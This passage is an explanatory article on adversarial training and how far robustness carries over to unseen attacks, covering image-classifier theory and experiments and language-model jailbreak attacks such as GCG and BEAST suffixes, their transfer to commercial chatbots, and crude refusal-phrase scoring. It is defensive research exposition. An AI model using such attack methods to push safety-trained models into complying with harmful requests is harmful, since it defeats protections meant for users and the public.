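# Does adversarial training protect against unseen attacks, and does model size help?

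## What it means for robustness to carry over to unseen attacks

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers attack their own model, collect the altered inputs that mislead it, and train it to answer those inputs correctly or, for a chatbot, to refuse them. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers. Language model developers now use versions of it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained model to comply with a request it should refuse. Developers have to choose which attacks to train on, but a real attacker can use others. How much protection remains against those other attacks, and whether larger models keep more of it, depends a good deal on what one counts as an unseen attack and how one measures protection.

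### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly labels 76.1% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. When Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, let an attacker shift each pixel's colour values by at most 4 levels out of 255, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

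Attacks on text work differently, because a word can't be shifted by 4 levels out of 255 as a pixel can. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, trained language models to sort spam from legitimate email. One legitimate message in their data is an automatic notice that a scheduled download has failed. Their attack adds ten tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) to the end of the notice, including stray words such as "debtors" and "rheumatoid". A human reader would still recognize a failure notice with some rubbish at the bottom, but the attacker hopes the model will classify it as spam.

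### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{w}\; \operatorname{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(w,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input and y its correct answer, both drawn from the data distribution D, and w stands for the model's weights. The loss L grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker may make any alteration δ in the set S, and the inputs produced by applying each one to x form the perturbation set of x. The inner maximum is the loss when the attacker chooses the most damaging allowed alteration. The expectation E averages that worst loss over the data, and the outer minimum means that the defender chooses weights to make the average as low as possible.

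For images, S usually limits the norm of δ to a budget ε. An ℓ∞ budget caps the change to any one pixel value, an ℓ2 budget caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, and an ℓ1 budget caps the sum of the absolute changes. For text, the plus sign stands for an edit to the text rather than numerical addition. S might be the set of all ten-token suffixes that can be added to a prompt. For a chatbot, x would be a harmful request and y a refusal.

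This formulation is appealing because it covers a whole class of attacks without listing them. If the loss were tiny for every member of S, no attack confined to S could succeed, however the attacker searched for it. In practice the guarantee is weaker, because nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different ten-token suffixes, and the loss surface around an image has many separate peaks. The formula also places no constraint on inputs outside S.

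### PGD, AutoAttack and GCG

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to approximate the inner maximum for images. It starts from a point inside the perturbation set, takes a small step in a direction that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step has left the set, and repeats. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes only one such step. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that a model that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone.

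Relying on that conjecture to test other defences turned out to be risky. Some defences produce misleading gradients that stop the attack even though harmful inputs still exist, a problem called gradient masking. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore combined four attacks into a test called AutoAttack. Two are self-tuning versions of PGD, a third looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, and the last searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. They ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. For all but one, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was lower by more than ten percentage points. One model had 89.48% accuracy against one PGD variant and 0.00% against the other.

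Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the counterpart for text, comes from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). It uses the model's gradients to shortlist token replacements that look likely to help the attack, tries them, keeps the best and repeats. Suffixes optimised on openly available models also worked on the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude at the time. An attack carrying over from one model to another is also called "transfer", but the question here is whether robustness carries over from one attack to another.

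### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Image studies mostly report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Language-model studies mostly report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the model err or comply. Converting one into the other depends on which inputs are counted, and studies differ on this. For example, Mądry's group trained a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. In Croce and Hein's test, it classified 87.14% of clean images correctly and 44.04% under AutoAttack, so it got 56% of all images wrong under attack. Howe and colleagues count only inputs that the model got right before the attack, which would make the attack success rate about 49%.

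For chatbots, the definition of a successful attack also varies. Howe and colleagues ask a second language model to judge whether the attacked model has answered a harmful question, and they include only questions that it refused before the attack. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) uses a cruder rule, which counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or "illegal". This rule would count gibberish as a successful attack and a fully compliant reply that used the word "illegal" as a refusal. Because definitions differ, success rates from different papers are rarely comparable, and it is much safer to compare results within one paper.

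### Four kinds of unseen attack

Papers use "unseen" to mean different things. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) uses it for other attack methods, training a detector on images produced by two attacks and testing it on four others. In *AMRM-Pure* (2026), the unseen threats are ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks on defences trained against ℓ∞ attacks. *Generalist++* (2025) extends the term to natural corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness, which involve no attacker. It helps to sort claims of robustness to unseen attacks by how the test attack differs from the training attack.

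The smallest difference from the training attack is a stronger search within the same perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model against seven steps of PGD. With the perturbation budget unchanged, its accuracy was 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), an early preview of the language-model work, Howe, Zając and colleagues trained models against 10 iterations of GCG and tested them against 30. On movie reviews, after ten rounds of training, the stronger attack succeeded about half the time against the smaller models and less than 20% of the time against the larger ones.

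A larger budget, by contrast, allows inputs that were never in the training set S. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a budget of ε = 0.3, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The network remained robust at every budget up to 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after. The equivalent in text would be to train on ten-token suffixes and test on twenty-token ones.

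The attacker may also keep the same threat model (the assumptions about what it may change, by how much, and what it knows) but use another method. The standard example for images is AutoAttack against a PGD-trained model. For the CIFAR-10 model above, Croce and Hein list a previously reported robust accuracy of 47.04%, which AutoAttack lowers to 44.04% at the same ε. Some of that drop may come from AutoAttack searching harder, so this kind overlaps with the first. In text, Howe and colleagues trained models on RandomToken, which keeps drawing ten random tokens until one draw works, and tested them on GCG, which optimises the ten tokens instead. GCG needs access to the model's gradients and RandomToken does not, so the two share a threat model only if the defender assumed from the start that attackers had that access. Their third attack, BEAST, differs from GCG in both method and budget,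 because it builds a suffix token by token and adds 25 tokens instead of 10.

The last kind is a new threat model, where the attacker alters something that the training attacks did not. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 trained on ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 38.9% against an ℓ∞ attack at 4/255, but averaged 10.0% against eight other types of attack, including warped images, coarse pixelation and optimised snowflakes. For text, Howe and colleagues trained models on adversarial strings at the end of the prompt, then tested them with the string 90% of the way through (an infix attack) or at the start (a prefix attack).

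The training objective covers only some of these kinds. A stronger search and a new method both stay inside S, so if a model fails against them, either training did a poor job of the inner maximum or the model never learned to withstand the full set on new inputs. A larger budget and a new threat model both go outside S, where the objective doesn't train for robustness, though the model may still have some. The numbers above come from different datasets and can't be ranked strictly, but they fit this reading, with losses of three or four points inside the set and almost 29 points outside it.

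### Relative transfer

A low score on an unseen attack does not by itself tell us how much adversarial training helped. The model may have resisted that attack to some degree already. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern image classifier without adversarial training, scores 0.0% on the ℓ∞ attack of Kaufmann and colleagues and 19.2% on their eight unseen ones, which is nearly double the score of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. So one has to compare each model with its own untrained counterpart. Relative transfer does this by dividing two gains:

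$$\text{relative transfer} = \frac{\text{gain in robustness on the unseen attack}}{\text{gain in robustness on the training attack}}$$

Both gains are measured against the same model without adversarial training. For the ResNet-50, training raised accuracy from 0.0% to 38.9% on the ℓ∞ attack and from 1.6% to 10.0% on the unseen ones. That gives 8.4 / 38.9, or about 0.22, so roughly a fifth of the gain carried over. (The ℓ∞ test used half the training budget, and a test at the full budget would give a different ratio.)

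The ratio can be negative. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on elastic attacks, which warp the image. At the larger budgets, this training generally raised accuracy against strong elastic attacks and lowered it against every other type they tried. They also note that ℓ2 and elastic budgets have no common unit, so pairing a gentle version of one attack with a harsh version of the other will make transfer look better or worse than it is. They recommend testing each attack over a wide range of budgets, from barely harmful to severe. I would also be wary of any single ratio when the gain on the training attack is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies noise.

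### Two meanings of "larger models are more robust"

Suppose a small and a large model both start with 10% robust accuracy on each of two attacks, and we then adversarially train both models on one of the attacks.

| Model | Training attack, before and after | Unseen attack, before and after | Relative transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% → 40% | 10% → 25% | 15 / 30 = 0.5 |
| Large | 10% → 60% | 10% → 35% | 25 / 50 = 0.5 |

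The large model is ten points more robust to the unseen attack than the small one. At both sizes, though, each point gained on the training attack brings half a point on the unseen one. The large model does better on the unseen attack because it gained more on the training attack, not because a larger fraction of that gain carried over. If it had reached 50% on the unseen attack, its relative transfer would be 0.8, and size would have made the robustness more general.

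"Larger models are more robust to unseen attacks" can mean that they score higher on such attacks, or that a larger share of the robustness they gain in training carries over. The score matters to someone choosing between these two models today, but the share matters much more to someone hoping that scale will eventually protect against attacks nobody has thought of. If relative transfer stayed at 0.5, even a model that reached 100% on the training attack would reach only 55% on the unseen one.

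Howe and colleagues found examples of both patterns. When they trained models on GCG and tested them on BEAST, robustness to BEAST improved in proportion to robustness to GCG at every model size, and larger models had no advantage. When they moved the adversarial string to the infix position, large models kept most of their robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model size did well when the string was in the prefix position.

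Training on RandomToken and testing on GCG gave a third pattern, and the conclusion changed between versions of the paper. In the 2024 preview, Howe and colleagues reported clear transfer only in the larger models. In the full paper, they reported that small models gained more. GCG's success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models benefited little from training on RandomToken, a weak attack. They suggest that simple defences are enough to bring the success rate against a small model down from almost 100%, but that a larger model needs more sophisticated defences to get it below 50%. A larger model can therefore gain less from the training even though it is harder to attack.

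## What can be proved about robustness to more than one kind of attack

A proof can cover every alteration in a perturbation set, whereas an experiment tests only the attacks it runs. Researchers have proved that robustness to one attack rules out robustness to another on some tasks, and that robustness carries over from one attack to another under certain conditions. Both kinds of proof rely on assumptions that real images and networks may not meet.

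### Norm geometry

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, which usually run from 0 to 1. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, about 0.031, an attacker can change every value by that amount. The Euclidean length of that change is 0.031 × √3,072, or about 1.74, more than three times an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. But an attacker with that ℓ2 budget can change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times as much as the ℓ∞ budget allows. Neither perturbation set contains the other, so a guarantee for one does not cover the other.

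A guarantee against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 changes also guarantees some robustness to the other kind, because each set of allowed changes contains a smaller version of the other set. The ℓ2 length of a change is never less than its largest entry, so a guarantee for ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 also covers ℓ2 changes up to 0.031. In the other direction, for 32 × 32 colour images, which have 3,072 values, a guarantee for ℓ2 changes up to 0.5 covers ℓ∞ changes up to 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. This limit shrinks as images get larger. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet photographs, it is only 0.33/255, which is less than one step of colour. Any robustness beyond these limits has to come from the data and the training.

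### A task on which no classifier withstands both attacks

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether one model can be robust to several perturbation types at once. They studied an artificial task that is simple enough for exact proofs. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

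$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,\,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

When d = 10,000 and α = 2, each weak feature has a mean of only 0.02 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 100. A classifier that predicts the label from the sign of this sum is right 97.7% of the time.

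If an ℓ∞ attacker can change every feature by 0.04, shifting each weak feature against the label moves the mean of the sum from 200 to −200, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can move the sum by at most 2, which leaves accuracy at 97.6%. If p₀ is 95%, a classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, because a shift of 0.04 cannot change the sign of a feature that is +1 or −1. But an ℓ1 budget of 2 is exactly enough to turn +1 into −1, so its accuracy under that attack is zero.

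One might hope that a cleverer classifier could use both kinds of feature and resist both attacks. Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 1 rules this out. With an ℓ∞ budget of 2η and an ℓ1 budget of 2, every classifier f has an average error rate R across the two attacks of at least one half:

$$\tfrac12\big[R(f;S_\infty)+R(f;S_1)\big]\;\ge\;\tfrac12$$

A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 does just as well as this limit.

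The proof considers an input whose strong feature points to +1 while its weak features lean towards −1. It could be a +1 example whose weak features an ℓ∞ attacker has reversed, or a −1 example whose strong feature an ℓ1 attacker has reversed. Inputs produced in these two ways have exactly the same distribution, so no classifier can distinguish them, yet their correct labels are opposite. A classifier's accuracies under these two attacks therefore sum to exactly 100%. Other attacks within the same budgets may lower accuracy further, so the sum of the two robust accuracies is at most 100%. For example, a classifier with 90% robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks can have at most 10% against ℓ1 attacks.

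Running two specialised models side by side wouldn't help, since their predictions would differ under attack and the defender couldn't tell which was correct. More data or a larger network wouldn't help either, because the theorem covers every possible function from inputs to labels.

Theorem 2 concerns ℓ∞ attacks and small rotations or translations. The features lie on a grid, the strong feature has noise with variance 1/α², and the attacker can move it to any of N positions. Shifting an image by up to three pixels in each direction gives N = 49. The weak features are interchangeable, so moving them doesn't help the attacker, but moving the strong feature makes it hard to distinguish from its noisy neighbours. Every classifier's average error across the two attacks is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), which approaches 1/2 as N grows. For α = 2, N = 49 and at least 200 weak features, Tramèr and Boneh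 show that one classifier has less than 10% error against the ℓ∞ attack and another has less than 10% against the shifts. They estimate numerically that no single classifier can have an average error below about 42.5% across both.

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, gave the weak features a fixed pattern of signs, so that shifting them changes the classifier's input. On the resulting task, they proved a trade-off between robustness to ℓ∞ attacks and accuracy when the features are shifted at random, rather than by an attacker.

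This does not show that the conflict is unavoidable for photographs. In the artificial task, the attacks remove the information that a classifier would need, so a human looking at the numbers could not classify them either. Researchers usually choose image budgets small enough that people still recognise the picture, so enough information must remain for a correct answer under either attack. Tramèr and Boneh do not claim that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They hypothesise that current models learn superficial statistics that share some properties with the features of the artificial task. The conflict in their own image experiments was much milder than in the theorem, as training against several attacks usually added 5–10% error compared with training against each alone.

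Real attacks may also leave traces of their type, unlike the attacks in the proof of Theorem 1. Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a defence that sorts attacked images by perturbation type, described in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it beat earlier adversarial training by more than 5% against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks taken together. Sorting of this kind could do no better than chance on Tramèr and Boneh's task.

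### Attacks that combine perturbation types

So far the attacker has had to pick one perturbation type for each input. A more flexible attacker could use part of each budget on the same input, for example 40% of the ℓ∞ budget and 60% of the ℓ1 budget. Tramèr and Boneh call this an affine attack.

Against a linear classifier, a mixture of two ℓp attacks is no stronger than the stronger of the two alone. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the features, so a 40/60 mixture moves the score by 40% of the change from one full attack plus 60% of the change from the other. This weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two changes. The same argument applies to a neural network wherever it behaves linearly across both perturbation sets. Tramèr and Boneh found that their CIFAR-10 networks were as robust to mixed ℓp attacks as to the stronger of the two single attacks.

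Non-linear classifiers have no such protection. Tramèr and Boneh changed the budgets in the artificial task to 1.5η for ℓ∞ and 3 for ℓ1, with α = 2, a strong feature that is right 97.7% of the time, and at least 200 weak features. They then built a classifier that uses only the sign of the strong feature and adds in the weak ones. Once an ℓ1 attacker has flipped the sign, pushing the strong feature further has no effect, and the remaining budget can do little damage to the weak features. The classifier's error is at most 35% against an attacker who can choose either type of attack but not combine them. But an attacker who uses two thirds of the ℓ∞ budget and one third of the ℓ1 budget can set the strong feature to zero and remove every weak feature's correlation with the label. The input then contains no information about the label, so every classifier has 50% error.

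This example bears on model size because it shows that a more expressive model can do better against a list of separate attacks and still have no defense when an attacker combines them. A linear classifier could not have reached 35%, because its robustness would then have extended to the mixed attack, which no classifier withstands.

Even against linear classifiers, an attack that mixes pixel changes with movement can be stronger than a free choice between the two. If the most damaging shift moves the strong feature to a neighbouring position, it uses 2 of the N units in the movement budget by Tramèr and Boneh's accounting. With N = 49, the attacker still has 96% of the ℓ∞ budget left. Their Theorem 4 shows that the mixture beats a free choice between the two attacks whenever the classifier gives every feature a positive weight and the strong feature the largest. The proof constructs inputs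 that the classifier gets right under each attack alone but wrong under the mixture. It doesn't estimate how common such inputs are.

Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) objected in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations and their Composition* that splitting the budget makes the attacker unrealistically weak. A slightly rotated image with imperceptible noise looks the same to people as one that is only rotated, so an attacker might as well use both budgets in full. They proved that, in nearly the same artificial task, no linear classifier can exceed 50% accuracy against such an attacker when the ℓ∞ budget is 2η, the movement budget is d/8 positions and d is at least 24.

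Since the proof covers only linear classifiers, Rowe and colleagues also trained neural networks on CIFAR-10. Their best network, trained on pixel attacks, spatial attacks and combinations of the two, classified 35.3% of images correctly under the full combination, where guessing would give 10%. Another network, trained on whichever single attack was worse for each image, scored 49.9% against an attacker restricted to one type at a time but 14.3% against the combination. The linear result therefore does not fully carry over to neural networks, but robustness to each type of attack alone was a poor guide to robustness against both together.

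### A bound on the gap between seen and unseen attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, looked for conditions under which robustness does carry over. Call the training perturbation set S and the set available to the real attacker T, where T contains everything in S and more. If a developer trains on ℓ∞ attacks and the attacker can also use ℓ2 attacks, T is the union of the two sets. Dai and colleagues split the model f into a feature extractor h, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a classifier g, which turns those numbers into an answer. They define the variation of h over T as

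$$V(h,T)=\operatorname{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x_1,\,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2\Big]$$

For each input, one finds the two permitted alterations whose features lie furthest apart, then averages that distance over the data. Their Theorem 4.2 bounds the extra loss from the unseen attack:

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\;\le\;\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T)$$

L_T and L_S are the model's average losses under the worst alteration in T and in S. The constant σ limits how fast the output of g can change with the features, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. The worst alteration in S also belongs to T, so its features can't be further from those of the worst alteration in T than the maximum distance in the definition of V. Multiplying that distance by σ and ρ bounds the difference in loss.

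The bound needs several assumptions:

- T must contain S, so a new perturbation type counts only when added to the old one.
- Both g and the loss must be Lipschitz, which means that finite caps σ and ρ exist. The error rate jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary and so has no such cap. The bound applies instead to a loss such as cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. A misclassified input always has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, so a limit on the loss does imply a limit on the error rate, but a looser one.
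- L_S is the true worst-case loss over the whole data distribution. PGD on a training set can underestimate it, both by missing the worst alteration and because the model may have overfitted. Dai and colleagues treat overfitting as a separate gap that needs its own bound.

A more practical difficulty is that V(h, T) depends on the attack that the developer has not seen. To get around this, Dai and colleagues assume an expansion function s, which converts variation on the training attack into a limit on variation under the unseen one:

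$$V(h,T)\le s\big(V(h,S)\big)\quad\text{and so}\quad L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le\rho\,\sigma\,s\big(V(h,S)\big)$$

The function must increase with its input, never fall below it, and shrink to zero as its input does. The inequality must also hold for every feature extractor that training could produce. If such a function exists, a developer can tighten the bound by reducing variation on the training attack alone. Dai and colleagues used this variation as a training penalty.

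An expansion function doesn't always exist. If S contains only the unaltered input, V(h, S) is zero for every model, no matter how much its features change under attack. For ℓp attacks, Dai and colleagues proved that a linear expansion function exists when h is linear and its condition number, the ratio between the most and the least it stretches an input, is bounded. The slope of that function can still be steep. For a linear extractor on CIFAR-10, doubling the ℓ∞ budget exactly doubles the variation, but adding ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5 to ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 can multiply the variation by up to 16, the ratio from the geometry above.

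Nobody has proved that the function exists for ordinary neural networks. Dai and colleagues measured variation on 315 saved versions of ResNet-18, a small image classifier, for each of two training attacks. All the points lay below a straight line with a fairly small slope. This is encouraging, but the saved versions came from only 15 training runs, and the definition requires the inequality to hold for every extractor in the class. Dai and colleagues also caution that their bounds can be quite loose and may predict loss on unseen attacks poorly.

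A model with low variation can still perform poorly, because the bound limits only how much worse the model gets under an unseen attack. A model that is already poor under the training attack satisfies it easily. For example, an extractor that gives the same features for every input has zero variation and therefore no gap between the two attacks, but its classifier makes the same prediction every time.

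The formula does not include the number of parameters, so larger models benefit only if they have lower variation or smaller constants. In one comparison by Dai and colleagues, the larger network did better against the training attack but worse against unseen ones. With standard ℓ∞ adversarial training on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 had 47.5% robust accuracy against the training attack, and the larger WideResNet-28-10 had 49.9%. When the attacker could also use ℓ2 changes of length 1, ResNet-18 kept 24.9% and the larger network 20.9%. With spatial warping instead of ℓ2 changes, the figures were 4.4% and 2.3%. The comparison covers two different architectures with one result each, so it is weak evidence for a trend.

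### A guarantee for every ℓp norm

A year before AutoAttack, Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, showed how guarantees for two norms can cover all the norms between them. Suppose a classifier's answer provably never changes within an ℓ1 budget ε₁ or within an ℓ∞ budget ε∞, and neither set contains the other. The answer is then safe anywhere in the union of the two sets. For an input of d values, the largest ℓp budget that fits inside this union is

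$$\Big(\epsilon_\infty^{\,p}+\frac{(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_\infty)^p}{(d-1)^{p-1}}\Big)^{1/p}$$

On CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein use ε₁ = 2 and ε∞ = 2/255. Together, these guarantee robustness to ℓ2 perturbations of up to about 0.037, barely more than the 0.036 that the ℓ1 guarantee gives alone.

An affine classifier, which is a linear classifier plus a constant, offers much more. Its decision boundary is flat, so if two points lie on the same side, every point on the line between them does too. Safety on the union therefore extends to the convex hull, the set formed by filling in all the lines between points of the union. The largest ℓp budget inside the hull is

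$$\frac{\epsilon_1}{\big(\epsilon_1/\epsilon_\infty-a+a^q\big)^{1/q}},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

where a is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. For the CIFAR-10 budgets, ε₁/ε∞ is exactly 255, and the ℓ2 guarantee comes to 2/√255, or 0.125, more than three times the figure for the union. The hull formula does not depend on the number of values in the image. For a 224 × 224 photograph with the same two budgets, the union would guarantee only 0.009, while the hull would still guarantee 0.125.

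A neural network built from ReLUs (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through) divides the input space into regions with flat sides and behaves as an affine classifier inside each one. Croce and Hein's guarantee for a correctly classified image therefore uses the distance to the edge of its region or to the nearest place where the answer changes, whichever is closer. If the region's edge lies very close to the image, the guarantee is tiny, even if every real adversarial example is far away. So they added a training penalty that pushes both kinds of boundary away from the training images, as measured in ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

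They then tested the trained networks against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together. They used verification software, which can also search beyond the image's own region, to get a lower bound on union accuracy, and actual attacks to get an upper bound.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Union accuracy, proved floor | Union accuracy, ceiling from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.0% | 79.2% | 87.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 81.4% | 47.1% | 56.5% |
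| German traffic signs | 84.0% | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.0% | 35.4% | 36.2% |

A CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained on all three attack types had higher clean accuracy (64.6%) and higher accuracy under the tested attacks (42.9%) than the certified network. But the verification software could not certify any image against all three types for this network, so a stronger attack might still lower the 42.9%. The certified network's clean accuracy is more than eleven points lower, but its certified accuracy is a lower bound that holds for every attack within the budgets. Those budgets are small, at 2/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.1 for ℓ2, compared with the 8/255 and 0.5 that are common in CIFAR-10 experiments.

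Tramèr and Boneh's theorem shows that every classifier's average error across ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks is at least 50% on their artificial task. On 1,000 MNIST test images, however, Croce and Hein's network has an error of provably at most 20.8% against any ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attack within budgets of 1, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. Handwritten digits therefore do not have the conflict between attacks that makes the artificial task impossible, at least at those budgets. They still might at larger budgets, since the ℓ∞ budget here is a third of the 0.3 that Mądry's group used for MNIST.

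Making a network larger doesn't obviously strengthen this kind of guarantee. The guarantee depends on the boundary nearest to each image, and every ReLU adds a boundary, so training a larger network means keeping more boundaries away from each image. Croce and Hein did not test how the method behaves as networks grow.

Even a guarantee for every ℓp norm leaves out many changes that people barely notice. Moving a picture of black and white stripes sideways by one pixel can turn some pixels from black to white, which far exceeds the perturbation budget for any of these norms. For this reason, *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) reports certified accuracy on the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ separately from a score for rotation, translation, scaling, shearing, contrast, brightness and patches stuck onto the image.

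## Image classifiers trained on one attack and tested on others

Theory does not settle how much robustness to one attack carries over to others on real images. The direct test is to train a separate copy of one network on each attack, then test every copy on every attack. Two research teams did this in 2019 and 2020, and later papers still use their figures.

### Four attacks on CIFAR-10

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 against four attacks. Two change pixel values, within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 or an ℓ2 budget of 1. The other two are StAdv, which warps the image by moving its pixels slightly, and ReColorAdv, which shifts its colours. Training used ten-step attacks. Testing used stronger attacks, with AutoAttack for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 and 200 steps for StAdv and ReColorAdv.

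| Training attack | Clean images | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warping | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% |
| Warping | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% |
| Recolouring | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% |

The network without adversarial training scores almost zero under every attack, so relative transfer is close to the ratio of two scores in the same row. It is 0.83 (39.5 / 47.8) from ℓ2 to ℓ∞, but only 0.39 from ℓ∞ to ℓ2. Relative transfer to warping is low from both ℓ2 (0.16) and ℓ∞ (0.10), and training on warping gives almost no protection against either pixel attack, with relative transfer below 0.01.

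A plausible reason is that a warp only moves existing colours. It leaves a patch of clear sky almost unchanged, so training on warps does not expose a network to the faint patterns that a pixel attack can add there. Conversely, moving a sharp edge by one pixel can change pixel values along it by far more than 8/255.

The recolouring column overstates how well protection transfers. Both pixel-trained networks gained more on recolouring than on their own training attack, for a relative transfer of about 1.1, but they still did worse on recolouring than the network trained on it, which scored 65.0%. Recolouring at this budget is a weaker attack, and relative transfer compares raw percentage points, so an easy test attack inflates the result.

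An attacker who can choose among the four attacks for each image succeeds much more often than any single column shows. Accuracy against this attacker, called union accuracy, was 1.0% for the ℓ∞-trained network, 4.0% for the ℓ2-trained one and 0.0% for the other two.

### Why ℓ2 training carried over better

The budgets may explain the asymmetry between ℓ∞ and ℓ2, though Laidlaw and colleagues did not test this. The largest change within the ℓ∞ budget has a Euclidean length of 1.74, as worked out earlier, so the ℓ∞ attack exceeds the ℓ2 training budget by at most 74%. But an ℓ2 budget of 1 allows an attack to change one value across its whole range, which is 32 times the ℓ∞ training budget, or to change 16 values by a quarter of their range. The ℓ∞-trained network can therefore face an attack that exceeds its training budget by much more than the ℓ2-trained network can, when each attack is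 measured in the norm used for training.

If this explanation is right, the asymmetry should shrink or reverse when the ℓ2 budget is smaller. *Not So Robust After All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2023) provides a rough check with other CIFAR-10 ResNet-50s, using an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.025, or about 6.4/255. The ℓ∞-trained network scored 68.3% on the ℓ∞ attack and 66.3% on the ℓ2 attack, while the ℓ2-trained network scored 75% on ℓ2 and 54% on ℓ∞, so ℓ∞ training carried over better. The ℓ∞ attack took only five steps, so the ℓ∞ scores are probably too high, but a stronger attack would lower both and make the reversal larger. Which norm looks more general on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to depend heavily on the budgets.

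Garaev and colleagues conclude that ℓ∞ attacks are more dangerous than ℓ2 attacks. I don't think their tests support this, because they mostly show that bigger changes do more harm. Their most damaging ℓ∞ attack on these networks could change every value by a quarter of its range. That gives a Euclidean length of up to 13.9, nearly 28 times their largest ℓ2 budget.

### A score that covers a range of budgets

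To avoid resting everything on one budget per attack, Kang and colleagues tested six. In the original 2019 version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which did not yet have Kaufmann as an author, they adversarially trained 48 models on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, using ResNet-50 throughout. They used eight attacks:

- ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks on pixel values
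- elastic warping
- a JPEG attack, which alters the frequency coefficients that JPEG compression uses to encode a picture
- simulated fog and snow, with the attacker choosing details such as the brightness and direction of the snowflakes
- Gabor noise, a striped texture laid over the picture.

They summarise a model's robustness to an attack A with a score called UAR, for unforeseen attack robustness:

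$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

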